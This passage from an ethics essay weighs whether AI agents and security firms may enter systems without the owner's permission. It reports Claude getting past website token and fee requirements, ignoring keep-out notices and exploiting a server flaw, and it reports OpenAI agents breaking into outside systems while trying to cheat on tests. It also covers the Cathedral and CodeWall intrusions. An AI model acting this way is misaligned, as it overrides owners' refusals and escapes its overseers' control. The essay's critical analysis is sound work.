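Even a free token matters, because owners use tokens to see who is making requests, limit how many each user can make, and cut off anyone who abuses the service. Consent has to be revocable, and cancelling a token is one of the main ways a website's owner can revoke it. A visitor who gets in without a token prevents the owner from revoking consent that way.

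One objection is that the owner may have been wrong to put up the barrier. Taxpayers have already paid for government statistics, for instance, so perhaps an agency should not charge them again. Someone who believes this can campaign against the fee, and a few people might evade it openly as a protest. But Claude and the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal were trying to finish tasks, not protesting.

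The second objection is that many obstacles on the web are accidental. Pages time out, and a spam filter may block everyone in Portugal. A slow server is not a refusal, so an agent that gets an error message can reasonably try again. An obstacle counts as a refusal if a reasonable visitor would understand that the owner put it there to keep out people in the visitor's position. Demands for payment or a token clearly count. When the meaning is unclear, an agent can report the problem to its user and let a person decide, which takes a few minutes.

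Owners can also refuse access by posting a notice that tells outsiders to keep out. This is as clear a refusal as a lock, though easier to ignore, and Opus 4.7 sometimes ignored such a notice in Anthropic's replays.

The other actions on real sites in the October review are easier to classify. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and the existence of a flaw does not mean the owner consents to entry. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Websites invite the public to fill in their forms, but only for genuine submissions.

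Anthropic's judgment that these cases had minimal impact is probably fair for an unpaid fee, but a harmless entry can still lack permission. Spafford proposed judging an act by asking whether it would seem sensible and proper if everyone did it. That question is hypothetical when one person avoids one fee, but less so for a model that runs in a great many copies at once, because the other copies may well do the same.

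Anthropic notified every government agency involved, which at least gives them the chance to object. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent most repeats during testing, but an agent that searches the web for a customer will still encounter sites that require tokens or fees, so it has to learn to accept being refused access.

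### Other people's data on a vendor's software

In the examples so far, each system has had one owner who could say yes or no. But many organisations now keep their records in software that another company runs, and the records are often about people who belong to neither organisation. Suppose the housing charity keeps its tenants' files in a program that a software company hosts for two hundred customers, and a security firm offers to test the program.

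The charity can let the firm test the charity's own account, including its settings and its staff's passwords. It cannot authorise an attack on the software company's servers, because it does not own them and other customers depend on them. The software company can authorise that attack, but it cannot let the testers browse the tenants' files, which it only stores on the charity's behalf. A full test therefore needs permission from both the charity and the software company.

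The charity can consent to some testing even though nobody has asked the tenants whose files it holds. The tenants gave the charity their details so that it could house them, and looking after those details includes checking that strangers cannot get at them. The charity can therefore let a tester open a made-up file or, if nothing else will do, look briefly at a real one. Giving each tenant a veto would make the system almost impossible to test, which would leave their files less safe.

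The charity cannot let the tester read through the files out of interest. The tenants never agreed to that, so the charity has no such permission to pass on. The usual rule that testers should look at as little as possible protects other people as well as the client, though it is often presented as a courtesy to the client. The charity therefore cannot waive the rule by telling testers to read whatever they like.

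### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's systems in October 2026 raises all of these problems. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company only months earlier. Anthropic had invited outsiders to test its systems, unlike the owners whose systems Claude had entered. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, describes the invitation as a bug bounty, while Chowdhary calls it an authorised vulnerability disclosure programme. Some companies use disclosure programmes only to receive reports of flaws, but Chowdhary describes one that also let outsiders test systems.

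Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. Cathedral then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, its agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, among other material.

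凤凰网 reports that the sales, HR and IT systems Cathedral entered also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model). Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off Cathedral's access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

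Cathedral had some permission, which is more than Claude had in any of Anthropic's four incidents. The days it spent on Anthropic's own software are probably the easiest part to defend, since a company that sets up a testing programme expects people to test its software. Anthropic disputes what Cathedral did next, complaining that it had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed all of its testing. Reports of the complaint do not identify the rules, and it matters a good deal which ones they were.

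Some rules of a testing programme set the limits of the permission, while others only tell people how to behave within it. A dinner guest who keeps his shoes on after you ask him to take them off is rude, but he is still your guest. If he goes into the bedroom after you ask him to stay out, he has no permission to be there. If Anthropic's programme excluded the business software, Cathedral's agents entered it without authorisation from the start. If the programme covered that software and Cathedral later gave an incomplete report, Cathedral broke a promise, but the entry was still authorised.

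An incomplete report would still be serious. A company allows an attack on its systems largely because it expects an honest account of what the attackers did. Without one, it faces the search that Spafford described. If a tester had planned from the start to withhold something, the company's consent would also not have been properly informed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Cathedral planned this.

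Even on a generous reading, the programme lacked the vendors' consent. Anthropic could let Cathedral into its own accounts, but it could not authorise attacks on other companies' products, which other customers also used. Cathedral says it notified the vendors whose flaws it had exploited. This was right, because they needed to know, but it did not replace permission beforehand. Attacking a private copy of the software would have avoided this problem if the vendors' licences allowed it, but outsiders often cannot copy hosted business software.

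Cathedral says in its defence that it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. This is a good answer to the objection that its agents went too far if the entry was authorised, but otherwise careful behaviour reduces the wrong without removing it. Limiting access also matters to Anthropic's employees, who had not agreed to let a startup see their pay. Somebody or some agent has to read at least a few messages to know that they are about advanced models. That may have been the minimum needed to show how serious the flaw was, but a list of the kinds of records the agents could reach might have been enough.

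Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk of connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone. He also thought that Anthropic had fallen short in managing its vendors.

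Stamos's assessment supports Cathedral on the value of what it found, and it is a fair criticism of Anthropic. But it does not settle whether Cathedral had permission, just as poor locks do not excuse a burglar. Anthropic's claim that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications does not settle this either, because a tester with full permission can still exaggerate its findings.

Anthropic's complaint about broken rules also applies to its own models. If an outsider with a partial invitation has to respect the limits of that invitation, an AI agent also has to respect a website owner's requirement for a token or a fee. Claude had less permission in those cases than Cathedral did, although the data Claude reached was far less sensitive.

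### CodeWall's entry into McKinsey's chatbot

In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, a chatbot that the consultancy McKinsey built for its staff. CodeWall had a much weaker invitation than Cathedral. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* explains that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target because the firm had a public responsible disclosure policy, a statement of how outsiders should report flaws. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with such policies.

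Within two hours, the agent could read and change Lilli's entire live database. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. McKinsey's staff used the chatbot to discuss clients, finances and possible mergers, so many people outside McKinsey also had an interest in those messages.

Price argues that CodeWall followed McKinsey's policy, which in his view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". This may be true of some policies, because companies sometimes use them to permit testing. But a policy that only tells people how to report flaws does not give them permission to test for them. Even when a policy does permit testing, the permission extends only as far as its guidelines, and neither Price's comments to The Stack nor CodeWall's own account establishes that McKinsey's guidelines covered Lilli's live database.

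An AI model does not obtain a company's consent by finding its disclosure policy. Checking for a policy when choosing a target was better than attacking companies at random, and it gave CodeWall somewhere to send its report. But somebody at CodeWall still had to read the policy and decide whether it permitted an unsupervised agent to attack a live system. If that was unclear, they could have emailed McKinsey's security team to ask.

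Like Cathedral, CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws, determine their scope and document them. A program can count records without anyone reading them, so the large totals do not disprove this. McKinsey says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that anyone accessed client data. But CodeWall also says its agent read individual employees' search histories, which revealed what they were working on. McKinsey could authorise a test of whether outsiders could reach those histories, but a test using a made-up account would have shown the same thing without exposing anyone's work.

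Price says that CodeWall reported the problem immediately and asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. The request was prudent, but it suggests some doubt about how explicit the authorisation was, although people with clear permission sometimes ask for safe harbour too. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours, and Price says its staff were friendly and corrected CodeWall's blog post before agreeing a publication date.

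An owner's later reaction cannot decide whether an entry was permitted. McKinsey was much more welcoming afterwards than Anthropic, although Cathedral had a better claim than CodeWall to an invitation. But McKinsey agreed to help with a blog post after the break-in, when CodeWall was going to publish something anyway.

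## The argument that probing without permission prevents greater harm

Cathedral and CodeWall both said that somebody had invited them. A developer could drop that kind of claim, admit that the owner never agreed, and argue that going in was right anyway because criminals would otherwise have got there first. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Many systems have serious flaws, and attackers will find them.
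2. If a developer probes those systems, it will find the flaws first and the owners will repair them.
3. No less intrusive method would get the flaws repaired.
4. The probing averts more harm than it causes.
5. When all of this is true, the harm averted overrides the lack of permission.
6. Therefore, the developer may probe without permission.

Only someone who orders an intrusion can use this argument, because an accidental intruder was not trying to protect anyone. It is probably the best defence of a deliberate intrusion, because those who make it admit that they lacked permission and take the victims of crime seriously. A hospital that loses its records to extortionists is much worse off than one that gets an embarrassing email from a stranger about a security flaw.

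### Volunteers who scan the internet

Some people already probe without permission on a large scale, and few object. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which had 172 volunteers at the end of 2025, scans the internet for systems with known flaws and writes to whoever can fix them, free of charge. It sent warnings about 508,391 vulnerable internet addresses in 2024 and 46,405 in 2025, when it handled fewer cases. Its response team, DIVD CSIRT, gives a higher 2025 figure of 90,304 but also reports a steep fall.

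DIVD's *Code of Conduct 2.1* acknowledges that the volunteers gather sensitive data "without informed consent" and work at the edges of the law. It requires them to serve no financial or political interest, use methods proportionate to the need, and choose the method with the least impact. They report flaws and leave the repairs to the owner.

DIVD probably could not ask first. Once criminals start using a new flaw, they would break in before DIVD could ask half a million owners for permission to check whether they need a warning. Most owners would presumably rather be warned.

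DIVD mostly uses less intrusive methods. It says that its members do not use intrusive exploits to confirm a flaw and never test whether they can crash a system. Its code does let them run harmless versions of attack programs when a scan is inconclusive, and it tells them not to download "too much personal data", which suggests that they sometimes download a little. DIVD's record is therefore good support for scanning and warning without permission, but much weaker support for a developer that wants to log in and look around.

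The Dutch government recognises DIVD's work but has not given the public a general licence to do the same. *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*, a page from the national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL), says that looking for flaws in other people's systems requires the owner's permission.

### The hiker and the cabin

The idea that an emergency can override an owner's rights is old. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) imagines a backpacker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains. The backpacker smashes a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm.

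Feinberg thinks that the backpacker is clearly justified and has infringed the owner's right without violating it. He borrows this distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. Anyone who acts against a right infringes it, but they violate it only if they also act wrongly.

Feinberg's main evidence is that almost everyone thinks the backpacker should pay for the damage. Some philosophers would say that the owner's right, fully stated, never applied in a blizzard, so the backpacker did not infringe it. Feinberg replies that the backpacker could then feel sorry for the owner, or be charitable, but would owe the owner nothing. On his view, a developer whose intrusion was justified would still have duties to the system's owner, including compensation.

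The cabin case is good support for the claim that permission can be overridden, but most probing is very different. The backpacker will die without shelter, knows it, and has nobody to ask. A developer that probes a thousand businesses is more like a backpacker who breaks cabin windows in summer to find out which cabins a burglar could enter. The developer is in no danger, does not know which businesses criminals would attack, and could email them to ask permission.

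A better comparison for a well-meaning prober is a walker who sees smoke coming from an empty cabin and breaks in to put out the fire. The walker is protecting the owner's property, and waiting for permission would defeat the purpose. DIVD's comparison with a fire brigade fits similar cases online well, where criminals are already using a flaw and a particular system shows signs of trouble. It does not fit entering systems that show no such signs to check them for flaws, because fire brigades do not break into houses that aren't burning to inspect the wiring.

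### Whether attackers come and owners repair

Serious software flaws are almost certainly common. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, so attackers with similar models will find many of them.

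A developer can still exaggerate how serious the flaws it finds are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the software's own maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. That is still a large share, but a developer that relied on its model's ratings would enter many systems to report flaws that were never very dangerous.

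The claim that owners will repair what the prober finds is weaker. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls earlier data showing this gap fishy and complains that Anthropic refused to release the details.

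There is a less suspicious explanation. By May, projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that month that many reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Some of this still applied in November because the reports kept coming. But another report does not protect a volunteer who already has two hundred unread.

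These figures may be too pessimistic for live systems, because many of their flaws are easier to fix. An owner can change a weak password in a minute, and McKinsey repaired the flaw in its chatbot within hours. But not all owners act so quickly. Koen van Hove, a doctoral candidate and DIVD researcher, studied how Dutch municipalities responded to a warning about a security problem. According to HITB's *Many Dutch municipalities do not yet respond adequately to security vulnerabilities*, 49 had left it unresolved, 10 had fixed it without telling whoever warned them, and 19 had handled the report properly.

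DIVD's cases from 2025 also had mixed results. SunGrow patched a flaw in its solar-energy platform that had exposed data from customers' devices. Sicomm, another software maker, ignored reports in 2022 and early 2025, then patched one of several flaws after DIVD published them. Schneider Electric did not patch a car charger because it had stopped selling it, but published advice on reducing the risk.

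Probing helps the owners who act on a warning, and its defenders can reasonably say that some repairs are better than none. But the other owners face a new risk, because somebody else now has a record of how to get into their systems. DIVD typically records its findings as lists of internet addresses and the flaws at each one, which would be very useful to a criminal. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that in a September 2026 attack on DIVD, an AI agent took full control of a system within seconds and stole data. DIVD CSIRT called its blog post about the attack "It was a matter of when, not if". A prober that expects to have its data stolen one day should count that among the risks of collecting data from other people's systems.

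### Project Glasswing and the less intrusive way

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good test of whether uninvited probing is necessary. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find flaws in their own software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

Companies have found thousands of serious flaws without having to break into anything. Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

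Giving owners the tool also helps with repairs, because they can read their own code, try a fix on a private copy, and decide which flaw to deal with first. An outsider who breaks in can only send a report, which may go unread. Anthropic reported that business customers had used another of its tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It said this was faster than its open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code.

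Even a developer that insists on doing the searching itself has plenty of permitted work. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation. Within those limits, its models had produced 37,966 possible findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. A developer with tens of thousands of findings waiting for review can hardly claim it needs to enter strangers' systems to find more. Anthropic plans to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

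OpenAI's experience in July supports the same conclusion. OpenAI ran Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, on its own network, and its models used a previously unknown flaw in the program to reach the internet. OpenAI usefully reported the flaw to the vendor, but the models had found it before they touched anyone else's computers.

One reply in defense of uninvited probing is that the Glasswing figures come mostly from Anthropic, which runs the project. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, and that projects had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. This is a good reason to doubt the exact numbers. But even if the true figures were half as large, the partners would have found thousands of serious flaws without anyone breaking in.

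The argument from necessity has some force for small owners such as a village clinic, which, unlike Apple, has neither a large security team nor a place in Project Glasswing. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that even open-source maintainers, who know their software well, have never been under more stress. The clinic's worst problem may also be an old password, which nobody will find by studying the software.

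A developer has gentler options than breaking into a clinic's system. They can email the clinic, offer a free test, work through its IT supplier, or explain how the clinic can check for the problem itself. If the flaw is visible from outside, a light scan is enough to justify a warning. Entering the system is necessary only if all of these would fail and the clinic would still act on a stranger's report of a break-in. That must be true of some clinics, but probably not many.

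### A thousand clinics

An invented example helps to show how much protection would be lost by asking first. Suppose there are 1,000 clinics, and criminals will attack 10 of them this year through flaws that a developer's AI agent could find. Half of all clinics patch when someone warns them. One probe in 500 causes an outage. If the developer writes to the clinics first, 60% agree to a probe.

| | Clinics probed | Attacks averted | Outages caused |
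|---|---|---|---|
| Probing all without asking | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Asking first | 600 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Extra from not asking | 400 | 2 | 0.8 |

Probing every clinic averts five attacks and causes two outages, which looks better than doing nothing. But the developer could also ask first and probe only the clinics that agree. Compared with that, probing every clinic averts only two more attacks and causes 0.8 more outages on average, all at clinics that did not agree to the risk.

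Probing without asking may still lead to less harm overall than asking first, because an attack is usually much worse than an outage. Extortionists might close a clinic for weeks and publish its patients' records, while an accidental outage might last an afternoon. If one attack is as bad as twenty such outages, the extra probing averts the equivalent of 40 outages and causes less than one. Anyone who rejects uninvited probing has to admit that rejecting it could result in more harm overall.

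The sum is right only if the unwilling clinics are like the willing ones, which seems unlikely. A clinic that ignores an offer of a free test may well ignore a warning too. If only a fifth of the unwilling clinics would patch, the extra probing would avert 0.8 attacks and cause 0.8 outages. But clinics that don't answer letters may also have worse security and suffer more than their share of attacks, which would make probing them more valuable.

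Some clinics may have refused because they know of a risk that the developer does not. A practice manager might know, for example, that the clinic's X-ray computer crashes whenever anyone scans the network. If one probe in 100 would cause an outage among the clinics that refused, the developer should expect four outages there rather than 0.8.

The table also leaves out the option of warning clinics without probing their systems. Suppose the developer tells the 400 unwilling clinics which flaws to look for, and a quarter of them check and fix the problem. That averts one attack and causes no outages, so probing without permission would avert only one more attack than the warning, while causing 0.8 outages.

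Probing can also do harm without causing an outage. If a tenth of the unwilling clinics notice the probe and each spends two working days finding out whether a criminal had broken in, the developer has taken 80 working days of other people's time. It may also have seen patients' records, which it then has to protect. And it has overridden the decision of up to 400 clinics about who may enter their systems, which matters even at the clinics where nothing went wrong.

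### Who does the sum

The developer chose all the numbers in that example. A small change can reverse the result, at least if we count an attack and an outage as equally harmful. If one probe in 200 causes an outage, the 400 unwilling clinics suffer two outages and avoid two attacks. A developer that has never probed a clinic does not know whether the right figure is one in 200 or one in 500, and it will be tempted to pick the one that lets it go ahead.

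Temptation is a bigger problem when whoever decides whether to probe stands to profit. A startup that breaks into a famous company gets newspaper coverage it couldn't afford to buy, and an AI developer gets to demonstrate how capable its model is. Schneier called even Glasswing, which relied on permission for its partners' software, "a fantastic PR move". DIVD's rule against serving financial interests removes much of this temptation. Its finances reflect that rule, since the few managers who used to receive some compensation returned to unpaid work in January 2026.

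A company's commercial motives do not by themselves make its probing illegitimate. A clinic's patients are just as safe whether the person who found the flaw was a volunteer or hoped for a bonus. A developer with commercial motives can still estimate correctly, but those motives are a reason to distrust estimates that nobody else has checked, and to suspect that the developer did not look very hard for a gentler method.

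An independent review could deal with much of this. The developer could submit its plan to a national cyber security agency or an association of clinics, with its evidence on outages and on what the clinics would do with a warning. People who gain nothing from the probe would then decide whether it was worth the risk. A developer with a good case should have little objection, unless criminals are already using the flaw and there is no time for a review. But a developer that has time for a review usually also has time to write to the clinics.

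### Whether a better outcome is enough

Even if the numbers are right and an honest outsider has checked them, it does not follow that the developer may go ahead. A dentist might gently check the mouths of sleeping train passengers for cancer, find a few tumours early and hurt nobody. Most of us would still want her to stop, because the passengers are entitled to decide who looks in their mouths, and she could ask them when they wake up.

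On this view, rights limit what people may do to each other even when the results would be good. If any small gain in welfare could override them, they would protect people only from intrusions that brought no net benefit.

The obvious reply is that a server is unlike a mouth, because an owner's control over a business computer is closer to a property right than to a right over one's body, though this does not apply to the patients' records on it. Feinberg offers property rights as perhaps the most plausible example of rights that can give way, so the objection does not rule out every uninvited probe. But it does show that the fifth premise permits too much. The backpacker in Feinberg's example broke a window to save her life, and the example would be much less convincing if she had done it to avoid a slight cold. A developer should override an owner's rights only when the harm averted is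 much greater than the harm imposed and there is no time to ask.

Overriding a refusal should also require a stronger justification than overriding silence. If 100 of the 400 unwilling clinics said no and the rest never answered, the developer has some room to guess what the silent ones would want, but it already knows that the other 100 object.

The best answer for defenders of probing is that a clinic that refuses a test is risking its patients' records as well as its own computers, without asking the patients. Perhaps most of them would want the test. If so, the clinic's refusal deserves less respect than a private person's refusal to let others read their diary.

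This is a strong point, but it mainly supports compulsory inspection. Health inspectors can enter a restaurant's kitchen without the chef's consent because customers could get ill. But inspectors have powers given to them by the public, rules about what they may touch, and a superior who takes complaints. A catering company that enters uninvited to check the fridge has none of these, however good it is at spotting unsafe food. Where no inspector exists, groups like DIVD partly fill the gap, and people tolerate them largely because they show restraint.

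### If every developer did the same

Any argument that permits one developer to probe the clinics also permits its competitors to. Suppose ten developers each probe all 1,000 clinics. On the original figures, they would cause about 20 outages. Criminals were only going to attack 10 clinics, so there would be two outages for each averted attack, even if the repeated warnings persuaded every clinic to patch. The first developer's probe may have prevented more harm than it caused, but the tenth would have almost nothing left to find.

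Widespread well-meant probing would also help criminals. A clinic's technician who sees one break-in attempt a month can investigate it. If she sees 30 a day, nearly all from AI companies, she will start ignoring them, and any criminal she catches could claim to have been doing research.

The developers could avoid the duplication by letting one of them probe and share the results, much as DIVD passes its findings to trusted partners. This would be far better than ten separate campaigns, but it abandons the original conclusion that a developer may probe whenever it calculates that doing so will prevent more harm than it causes. A coordinator would instead have to decide which systems to probe and who may do it, and the owners would probably want a say too.

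### Measuring dangerous abilities before release

Besides finding flaws for owners to fix, developers have another reason to test their models on real systems. They need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it, and tests on a mock-up may mislead them. The mock-up might be easier to break into than a real company's systems because no security staff are defending it, or harder because its builders accidentally made the task impossible. On this argument, a developer that tests only on mock-ups may release a model that is much better at crime than anyone expected.

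July's events lend this argument some support because they provided useful information about what models can do. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", and that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. Anthropic has called for wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test against the risks.

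A developer can test a model under realistic conditions with the target's consent. Companies already let human penetration testers attack their live systems, and a developer can pay a willing company to let a model do the same. If only a few managers know about the test, the security staff will respond as they would to a real attack. The developer and the company can also agree in advance on how to stop the model and what to do with any data it obtains. Companies that volunteer may be better defended than most, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is, but the developer can partly correct for this by paying some poorly defended companies to take part.

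Accidental intrusions are also a rather poor way to measure what models can do. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its models got in through basic mistakes such as weak passwords, which shows little about the limits of their abilities. The Hugging Face attack was more informative, but OpenAI had to work out afterwards what its models had done.

Outsiders also bear much of the risk of realistic testing. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The Attorney General also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the risk to outsiders is too regular to treat as a rare side effect of good science.

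A developer needs to measure a model realistically only if it intends to release the model or keep using it. If it cannot find a willing target or keep its tests contained, it can wait. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened the controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", so it evidently found some delay acceptable. The developer might object that a less careful rival will release a similar model in the meantime, and that defenders need to know what to expect. That may be a good reason to measure quickly and to pay a willing company well for its help, but a rival's carelessness does not entitle the developer to enter a stranger's computers without permission.

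## What the rules for good-faith security research excuse

Several governments partly accept the argument that uninvited testing prevents harm. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands decline to charge some people who break into systems to get flaws fixed, and laws in Belgium and Portugal protect such people. A developer could fairly ask why ethics should be stricter than the criminal law.

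These rules deserve some weight, because the officials who wrote them had to balance the interests of owners and researchers. But conduct that the rules excuse is not necessarily right, since lawmakers are also influenced by lobbying and by what they can enforce. Lawmakers also disagree with one another, so research that is legal in Belgium can be a crime in the United Kingdom.

### What American prosecutors look for

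The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it, in the wording quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *DOJ Announces It Will Not Charge CFAA Violations for Good-Faith Security Research*. In May 2022, the government told federal prosecutors not to use the law against good-faith security research. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* gives three conditions:

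1. The person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
2. They do so in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
3. They use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or online service, or the people who use it, safer.

Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

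The policy sets out when prosecutors should decline to bring charges, but it does not change the Act. A later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval, state prosecutors do not have to follow it, and the system's owner can still sue. The department now keeps the announcement in its archive, with a warning that the information may be outdated.

### The Dutch tests and the Menlo principles

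In the Netherlands, prosecutors and courts consider whether an uninvited tester acted in the public interest, whether they did only what that purpose required (proportionality), and whether a less intrusive method would have achieved it (subsidiarity). Officials still advise getting the owner's permission, so these criteria mainly help someone who has already entered a system without it.

Suppose a student notices that a hospital's website is showing him other patients' test results. He probably passes if he opens one to confirm the flaw and then tells the hospital, but he fails on proportionality if he downloads four hundred, even though his aim is the same. If he could have confirmed the flaw using a friend's account with the friend's agreement, opening even one stranger's results is hard to defend on subsidiarity.

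Academic researchers have a broader guide in *The Menlo Report* (2012), which adapts the 1979 Belmont Report on the ethics of biomedical and behavioural research to computing research. According to section 6.4, "Four principles", of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned the work partly because of ethical failures by computer security researchers.

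The two reports together give four principles. Respect for Persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, which normally requires informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks low and making sure the benefits justify them. Justice concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. A team that tested a risky scanner only on poor clinics, because they were unlikely to sue, would be acting unjustly even if the study did a lot of good. Respect for Law and Public Interest means obeying the law and being open enough about methods for others to hold the researchers to account.

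### Safe harbours in Belgium, Portugal and Britain

Belgium has turned similar ideas into detailed law. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the government body that receives flaw reports, last updated its guidance in August 2025. The law protects any person or company that looks for flaws without fraudulent or malicious intent and follows its rules. Researchers must send a short report to the owner and the centre within 24 hours of discovering a flaw, and a full one within 72 hours. They may not publish details without the centre's agreement, or ask for money unless the owner agreed beforehand. They need a written agreement before testing police, defence or certain nuclear systems.

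Belgian researchers may copy data if they need it to demonstrate a flaw. But the centre warns that malicious software, phishing, password theft, brute-force attacks and deleting data may be disproportionate. Researchers must stop once they have demonstrated the flaw on a small scale, because the aim is not to find out "how far one can penetrate". The protection covers only liability under Belgian law, so it is of limited use to a company whose agents can quickly reach systems in many countries.

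In December 2025, Portugal's government published a decree-law that revised the country's cybercrime law to protect people who help find flaws in good faith, according to HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research*. It took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Santos (2026), *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity*. Researchers must aim only to find flaws they did not create, and must help improve security by disclosing them, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*. They must also delete any data they obtained within 10 days of the flaw being fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*.

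Britain's *Computer Misuse Act* (1990) outlaws unauthorised access and has no special defence for security research. In May 2026, the government announced that it would amend the Act. In July, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reported that the changes were expected in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

People briefed on the planned defence told the cybersecurity news site The Record that it would cover only scanning, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. According to the site's report, *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, researchers would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which only about 300 people hold.

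### Whether the purpose was security

An ordered intrusion has the best chance of meeting the first American condition. Cathedral and CodeWall both went looking for flaws and reported them. They presumably also wanted publicity, so whether they meet the condition depends on how strictly "solely" is read. Excluding everyone who hopes to benefit would be harsh, since bug bounty hunters work for money too. It is more sensible to judge people by what they do once they are inside. Someone who is paid to find a flaw could then still meet the condition, but not if they also used their access to collect promotional material.

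On this reading, CodeWall is a borderline case of good-faith research. Its agent read McKinsey employees' search histories, which helped to show how serious the flaw was but also made the blog post more striking. Under the Belgian rules, CodeWall would have needed the national centre's agreement before publishing a post that identified McKinsey and the flaw.

Tests that leak into other people's systems don't meet the condition. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure their agents, and the agents were searching for a way to cheat on the test. Nobody was looking for flaws in Hugging Face's systems so that Hugging Face could fix them.

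OpenAI may not need the policy, because the Act applies only to intentional access and nobody there seems to have intended the break-in. But a developer that says the access was accidental cannot easily also claim it was done to test security, because that would mean it was deliberate.

AI agents that overreach do not qualify as good-faith security researchers either, because they enter systems to finish some other task. The US Department of Justice says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a criminal charge. It wants prosecutors to focus on people who have no authorisation, or who know that part of a computer is off limits and enter it anyway. An agent that recognises a barrier and gets around it behaves much like the second group, but the staff who assigned the task may not have known about the barrier. That makes prosecution difficult, even though the agent was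 not doing security research.

### Whether measuring a model counts as security research

A developer could reply that measuring a model is itself security research, because the developer uses the results to build safeguards that protect every online service, including the one the model entered. The third American condition makes this argument sound plausible, because it only requires the findings to help the class of services the computer belongs to.

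That class cannot sensibly be the whole internet, or the condition would allow people to enter any computer for almost any research into hacking. The first condition is a bigger problem, because it requires the person to be testing for a security flaw, whereas a cyber evaluation tests the model. Similarly, a carmaker that crashes a new car into your garden wall is testing the car, even if it notices that the wall was crumbling and tells you.

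It helps to ask whether the research could have used a replica. Checking a particular clinic's passwords requires that clinic's system, but a developer that only wants to score its model can use any realistic target. The tests that leaked into real systems in 2026 were supposed to use invented targets.

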